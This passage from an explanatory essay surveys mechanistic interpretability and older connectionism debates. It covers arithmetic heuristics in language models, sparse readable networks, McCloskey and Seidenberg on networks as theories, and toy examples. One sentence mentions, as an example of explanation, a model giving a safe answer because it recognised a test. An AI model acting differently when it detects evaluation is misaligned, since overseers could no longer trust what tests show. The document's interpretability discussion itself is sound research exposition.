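Other language models also seem to add without the school method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3. They found that a small share of the neurons did most of the arithmetic, and that each of these followed a simple heuristic. A neuron might respond when one of the numbers was in a certain range, or when the result would leave a certain remainder when divided, and then raise the scores of matching answers.

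No single heuristic has to be reliable. Suppose a model is adding 36 and 59. One neuron favours answers from 90 to 99, another favours odd answers, and a third favours answers that end in 0 or 5. Only 95 meets all three conditions. Nikankin and colleagues found that the combination of heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy. They concluded that the models neither followed a general algorithm nor simply memorised their training data.

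Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark came to a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that three models represented numbers along a helix, or spiral. A number's place on the helix combines its size with its position on several circles, including one that repeats every 10. To add two numbers, the models combined their positions much as the small network did for modular addition.

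GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, so the same networks have been given both descriptions. The descriptions may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 repeats its response every 10 numbers, which is what a circle with a period of 10 would produce. "A bag of heuristics" describes the neurons one at a time, while "trigonometry" describes the pattern they form together. But the descriptions imply different mistakes. If the model depends on separate heuristics, it should fail on numbers that too few of them cover, whereas a single procedure should work about equally well on all numbers of similar size.

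### Training networks to be readable

In all these studies, researchers began with a finished network and tried to recover its procedure. In November 2025 a team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao described an attempt to train language models whose procedures would be easier to find. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has connections to thousands of others. The team forced most of the weights to be exactly zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

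They trained these models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The part of the network responsible is small enough to describe in full:

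1. In the first layer, one neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in the same layer distinguishes double marks from single ones.
3. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.
4. The model writes the matching mark.

This is very close to a written rule. "The opening mark" works like a variable, because the same steps apply wherever the mark is and whatever text follows it.

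Another task was closing lists in Python, where the model has to distinguish a single list from a list within a list. A programmer would count the opening brackets, but the model averaged a signal from them over the preceding text and compared the result with a threshold. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. In this case, the rule "count the brackets" only approximates what the model does, and researchers can use the weights to find where the rule fails.

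According to OpenAI, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could make larger models more capable at a given level of sparsity, but they did not know how to keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. The largest language models have many thousands of times as many. The researchers also trained connections between a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that a reader could study a behaviour in the sparse model and then change it in the ordinary one, but this work was preliminary.

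It takes less computation to make only some of the connections sparse, after ordinary training. In December 2025 Florent Draye and colleagues reported doing this for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In models with up to a billion parameters, they removed more than 99 percent of these connections with almost no loss in prediction quality. This makes it much easier to trace where information comes from, but it does not simplify the blocks of neurons, where much of the arithmetic in language models takes place.

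### What remains of the original claims

Rumelhart and McClelland were right that a network can learn rule-like behaviour without being given a rule, and the evidence for this no longer depends on their past-tense model. They also suggested that rules only describe a network's behaviour from outside, but this is not true of all networks. Some acquire rules during training. The formula for modular addition and the steps for matching quotation marks describe how networks get from input to output, and interventions confirm these descriptions.

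Pinker and Prince's criticisms of the 1986 network, including their complaint about its training schedule, have held up well. They also expected that connectionist models could overcome these problems only by borrowing from theories of rules. That seems too strong, although later networks did restore the order of sounds that the original encoding had discarded. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network is not systematic just because it is a network. But their alternative, that a successful network merely implements an already known symbolic theory, does not fit a network that adds by rotating positions on a circle.

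Smolensky's view fits the bracket task and the arithmetic of language models best, because in both cases a familiar rule predicts most answers but the network computes them differently. It fits the quotation marks less well, because there the network's mechanism is nearly the same as the rule. Whether a trained network contains rules therefore has to be settled separately for each task and network. The clearest evidence of rules so far comes from small networks, narrow tasks, or models trained at great expense to be readable. For most of what a large language model does, nobody has yet traced enough of the computation to say.

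## What would count as explaining a trained network

The people who wrote MYCIN's rules had some idea of what each rule was for before the program applied it. People who look for rules in a trained network usually start when it already works and have to discover what those rules are for, so they need another way to decide when they have explained the system.

### Building first, studying afterwards

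In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply them to neural networks. The computational level is the machine's goal and why its strategy suits that goal. The algorithmic level is the steps the machine follows and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level is the physical system that carries out the steps. For a pocket calculator, the levels might be addition, the procedure of adding digits and carrying, and the circuits.

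A programmer typically works downwards through these levels. According to French and Thomas (2015), Marr's own analysis mostly went in this direction too. Connectionists assumed instead that higher levels of organisation arise from lower ones, and that the lower levels explain the higher.

The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), used the idea of a competence model, which describes the abstract structure of a solution but leaves open the exact procedure. A grammar, for example, specifies which sentences are correct but not how anyone forms them. Classical cognitive scientists expect the mind to work by using the knowledge in such a model, consciously or not, so they can write the model first and then look for a program that applies it. A network can become competent without anyone having written a model, so researchers who want one have to work it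 out from the trained network.

Clark described two ways the model might then relate to the network. On Smolensky's view, the model describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network does not work by using it. On what Clark called a "rogue" view, the system has two parts or aspects, one of which embodies the model. In OpenAI's sparse models, the bracket task roughly fits the first view and the quotation mark task roughly fits the second.

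In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark later argued that connectionism also changes what needs explaining. Classical researchers mostly tried to discover which representations the mature mind uses, and finding them would have completed most of their work. Networks can form new representations during training, so researchers can also ask where these come from. The family-tree network, for example, did not distinguish generations at first, and the facts it was trained on explain why it came to do so. LibreTexts' *Architectural Connectionism* recommends building a network first and then reverse-engineering it, which suits this aim.

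Training only partly reverses the order of understanding a program before building it. The trainer writes down a goal as a loss function, and the weights fully record the implementation. The trainer does not know the algorithm, which is roughly what Turing expected of a learning machine's teacher. For a language model, even the goal is partly unclear, because "predict the next token" does not specify what the model is doing when someone asks it about a rash. Programmers do not always understand a program before building it either, as Clancey found when he tried to work out what MYCIN's rules were for.

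### McCloskey's objection

In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, Green (2001) imagines a historian who trains a network on the political and economic conditions before many past uprisings until it gives the right outcome for each, and asks whether the network would teach anyone about revolutions. Given the conditions in France before 1789, it "predicts" the overthrow of the government, but its hidden units do not correspond to anything in history or political science. Green concludes that the network embodies no theory of revolution and is just a machine for computing the right results.

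The psychologist Michael McCloskey had made a similar argument in 1991. His article *Networks and Theories* holds that connectionist networks are neither theories of human thought nor simulations of such theories. His main example was a network that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland had trained to pronounce written words, and which reproduced many findings about human readers. The argument goes roughly as follows:

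1. A theory of an ability has to identify the properties of the mind that produce it and explain how they do so.
2. A network that reproduces the ability has many properties at once, including its number of units, its way of encoding words, its training examples and its learning rule. Its makers chose some of these because of their hypothesis about the mind and others for convenience.
3. A good match with human behaviour does not show which properties were responsible. The match may come from a choice that has nothing to do with the hypothesis.
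4. The makers may be unable to tell, because training set the weights and the units interact in complicated ways.
5. They therefore have a second system that behaves like a person, but not yet an explanation of either.

Pinker and Prince's complaint about the past-tense network's training schedule shows that the third step describes a real danger.

McCloskey still thought networks could help researchers develop theories. He compared them to the animals that biologists study to learn about people. A network is easier to experiment on than a person, but someone still has to work out how it functions and whether people function the same way.

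### Seidenberg's reply

Seidenberg answered in the same journal two years later with *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*. He accepts that some researchers use networks only to implement existing theories or as a statistical tool, but argues that connectionism can also provide a small set of general principles that apply to many abilities. *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (Goldsmith, 1998) quotes his distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory organises experimental results and predicts new ones, while an explanatory theory derives those results from a few concepts that are "independently motivated rather than task- or phenomenon-specific", together with facts about the particular domain.

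One of Seidenberg's examples was a link between two facts about reading. People read common words faster than rare ones, and they read a word more slowly if its spelling is misleading, as in "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint" or "hint". But a misleading spelling hardly slows them down on a very common word such as "have", even though "gave" and "save" suggest a different pronunciation.

A single network can explain this without a separate mechanism for exceptions. Each encounter with a word adjusts the weights in favour of its pronunciation, and encounters with similar words adjust many of the same weights. In this invented example, a common word adds 4 to the sum at an output unit and a rare word adds 1. Similar words add 1 if they agree with the pronunciation and subtract 1 if they don't. The unit applies a sigmoid to the sum, and the table gives the resulting activation.

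| | Similar words agree | Similar words disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Common word | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Disagreement lowers the sum by 2 in both rows, but it makes little difference to the common word because the output has almost levelled off. This explanation doesn't mention any particular weight, and it would apply to any network that adds both influences into one sum with a limited output. It also meets Seidenberg's condition that the principle have support from elsewhere, since the same levelling-off explained why Dawson's perceptron failed to show overexpectation.

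Researchers can also find out by experiment which of a network's properties matter. Goldsmith describes how David Plaut and Tim Shallice (1993) did this with a network that modelled deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients make both visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot", and errors of meaning, such as reading "cat" as "dog". An earlier network had made both kinds of error when its makers damaged it. Plaut and Shallice varied the task definition, architecture, training procedure and scoring method, and found that the pattern of errors hardly depended on any of them. Every version had learned stable patterns of activity for word meanings, and similar patterns moved towards these stable ones. Plaut and Shallice concluded that these "attractors" were the critical property.

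This is the kind of answer that McCloskey wanted, and it came from comparing many networks rather than examining one. Goldsmith says that theories come from scientists, not from models. One can therefore accept McCloskey's main point and still reject the conclusion that networks explain nothing. The method is hard to apply to large language models, because few people can afford to retrain one dozens of times with different designs. Seidenberg's principles also explain patterns across many words better than they explain why a network got one word wrong.

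### Ramsey, Stich and Garon on separate causes

When people explain an action, they usually cite a particular belief or desire. Suppose Alice goes to her office, where she could check her messages and talk to her assistant. Each is a reason for her to go, but it makes sense to say that she went only because of the messages. This explanation assumes that the two reasons are separate states, and that one can cause the action while the other does nothing.

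The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that certain networks do not store each belief as a separate state. They trained a small network to judge 16 simple sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. The network used the same weights for every sentence. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, its weights differed throughout, so no part of it corresponded to the added sentence.

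Even a single unit shows the problem. Suppose its two inputs encode "Dogs have fur" as (1, 1) and "Fish have fur" as (1, −1). With both weights at 0.5, the unit correctly outputs 1 (true) for the first sentence and 0 (false) for the second. Each weight contributes to both answers, so setting the first weight to 0 changes both, to 0.5 and −0.5, instead of removing only one fact. For the same reason, nobody can attribute the first answer to a stored fact about dogs that is separate from what the unit stores about fish.

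Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works this way, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them don't exist. Stich later stressed that the argument applies only to certain connectionist models of belief. The argument also matters for networks themselves, since "the model gave a safe answer because it recognised a test" is the same kind of explanation as "Alice went because of her messages".

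One reply is that a network may have separate states in its activations even if it has none in its weights. "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fur" could produce clearly different activation patterns in the hidden units, with different effects. Clark considered a similar idea in answering the philosopher Paul Churchland, who also doubted that the brain contains anything like individual beliefs. Clark wrote that if part of a network's activation space is dedicated to representing that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, it is unclear why this should not count as an inner item that corresponds to the belief. But he thought it unrealistic to expect a single network to represent such familiar contents. Ramsey and colleagues objected that activation patterns are brief, whereas people still believe things they are not thinking about.

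Clark defended belief mainly by arguing that ordinary talk about it describes a person's overall abilities and makes no claim about separate inner causes. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) recounts that Clark added two conditions to rule out cases such as a robot that runs on a gigantic look-up table. A being with concepts must be able to recognise its own past mistakes in applying them, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve them. Stich was fairly sure that his cat could not meet the first condition, although his family would insist that it has beliefs. He thought that only empirical research, not armchair philosophy, could establish what ordinary people mean by a belief.

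### Evidence for separate states

Stich also complained that connectionists rarely said what they meant by "representation". He asked when a network in training starts to represent a pattern, and when, if ever, it misrepresents one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests that make such questions easier to answer. An activation pattern represents a property if it passes all three:

- **Information:** a probe can predict the property from the activations.
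- **Use:** removing the information makes the network worse at tasks that depend on it.
- **Misrepresentation:** inserting the information into the activations for another input makes the network more likely to treat that input, wrongly, as having the property.

Settling the dispute with Ramsey and colleagues requires a further test, because a pattern can pass these three without being separate from others. If the pattern for "Dogs have fur" is a separate state, removing it from a network's activations should change the network's answers about whether dogs have fur or need brushing, but not its answers about cats' fur or dogs' legs. If researchers cannot change the answers about dogs' fur and brushing without also changing the others, Ramsey and colleagues are right about that network. To find out whether the fact is also stored separately, researchers would have to test whether they can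 make the same selective change by editing the weights.

Experimental results on language models differ for activations and weights. Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" supports the reply about activation patterns, but many similar swaps failed. ROME's edits to weights had wider side effects, which fits the claim that facts are not stored separately, although an imprecise edit could have side effects even if they were.

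A model could therefore lack separate stored beliefs but still have separate states while it works on a question. That would be enough to cite a cause for a particular answer. Experiments on language models cannot settle whether the same is true of people, because that is a question about brains.

### The mechanism in the finished network

Researchers now disagree more about which part of the process to explain than about whether networks are theories of the mind. Many try to explain how the finished network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties. Such an explanation must concern the network itself, rather than the software that samples its tokens or gives it tools. It must also refer to things that are really in the network, trace causes step by step from input to output, and make claims that experiments could refute.

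They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the activations in the network's layers. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was only behaviourally faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has one ideal explanation of this kind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and the small networks that fit several explanations support this view. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. Similarly, a larger sparse autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, and either description may be better for a particular purpose, though an explanation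 can still be wrong at any level. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on what someone wants to do with an explanation.

Williams and colleagues also warn that "feature" can mean either something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, or what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Šekrst and Geld's doubts about natural language autoencoders concern the second meaning.

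The search for mechanisms may also fail, whatever the method, if people cannot understand the procedures by which networks generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the search depends on the conjecture that people can understand these procedures, which they call explanatory optimism. The network that adds on a clock supports the conjecture for one small task.

### The laws and the recipe behind it

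Simon and colleagues want to explain the training process instead. They compare their proposed theory, which they call learning mechanics, to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Much of physics describes large systems by summary quantities, such as temperature, without following every particle. Learning mechanics would similarly predict quantities such as a network's average error. Existing results include scaling laws, which describe how error falls as networks and datasets grow, and exact solutions for simplified networks. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, and they admit that practitioners still make little use of theory in their everyday work.

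Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording defended a more compact kind of explanation in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and they considered this code far easier to understand than the trained network, which has millions of weights. On this view, a useful explanation consists mainly of the architecture, objective, learning rule and data. They suggested that neuroscientists should likewise concentrate on how brains develop and learn.

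### One bottle, three explanations

A hypothetical mistake shows how the three approaches differ. A recycling plant trains a single unit to recognise glass bottles. The first input is 3 for a green bottle and 0 for a clear one, and the second is 1 for a thick rim and 0 for a thin one. In the training photographs, every glass bottle is green with a thick rim and has a target of 1, and every plastic bottle is clear with a thin rim and has a target of 0. Starting from 0, the Widrow-Hoff rule brings the weights to 0.3 for colour and 0.1 for the rim. The plant treats any weighted sum above 0.5 as glass. A green plastic bottle with a thin rim then scores 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the plant wrongly sorts it as glass.

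| What one explains | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Why did this network call this bottle glass? | Colour contributed 0.9 and the rim contributed 0. Changing the colour input to 0 would change the answer. |
| The laws of training | Why did training produce a network that relies on colour? | With weights that start at 0, the stronger of two cues that always agree gains more weight. |
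| The compact description | What did the developers specify, and what did they leave open? | They rewarded correct labels but included no green plastic or clear glass, so colour worked as well as the rim. |

Each answer helps with a different decision. The mechanism shows what to change for this bottle. The law lets us predict, before training another unit, that a unit with a colour value of 1 and a rim value of 3 would give the same bottle only 0.1 and sort it correctly. The description suggests repairing the unit by adding green plastic bottles with thin rims to the training data, which would bring the weights to 0 for colour and 1 for the rim.

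But the description does not determine which network the plant gets. The starting weights also matter, as they did with the fire alarms. If they had been 0 and 1, the same training would have produced a unit that sorted the new bottle correctly. Someone who has to justify a particular decision therefore needs the mechanism, while someone choosing data for the next network may learn more from the description or the law.

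All three kinds of explanation are harder to obtain for a large network. Its mechanism may involve thousands of units, and the laws are best understood in simplified cases. The code may be short, but the data can include billions of words or images, and reading the code does not reveal which coincidence in the data will matter.

### "Grown, not built"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Hyperdimensional makes the same point by contrasting a plant with a bridge, and calls it a truism that is true. The comparison is accurate in that nobody chose the individual weights or planned the finished mechanism. It also suggests studying how a network developed, as Cammarata did with the "do it yourself" neuron.

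But the comparison also understates the developers' role. The recycling plant's mistake came from photographs that somebody collected. Unlike a gardener, who does not design the seed, developers choose the architecture, the objective and how the weights start. The weights also stop changing when training ends, unless someone starts it again.

A trained network is far easier to examine than a plant. Anyone who has its weights can record every activation, repeat an experiment exactly, or make a copy and change a single number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell. People who can use a commercial model only through a website lack this access because of a company's decision, not because of how the network was made.

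Complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding, even when people built it. In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an early microprocessor running three video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped only one of the games from running. The chip's transistors carry out general operations that any program can use, so it would be a mistake to conclude that these ones were dedicated to that game. Jonas and Kording could recognise the mistake because engineers already knew how the chip worked. Researchers who study a trained network have no such design to check their conclusions against.
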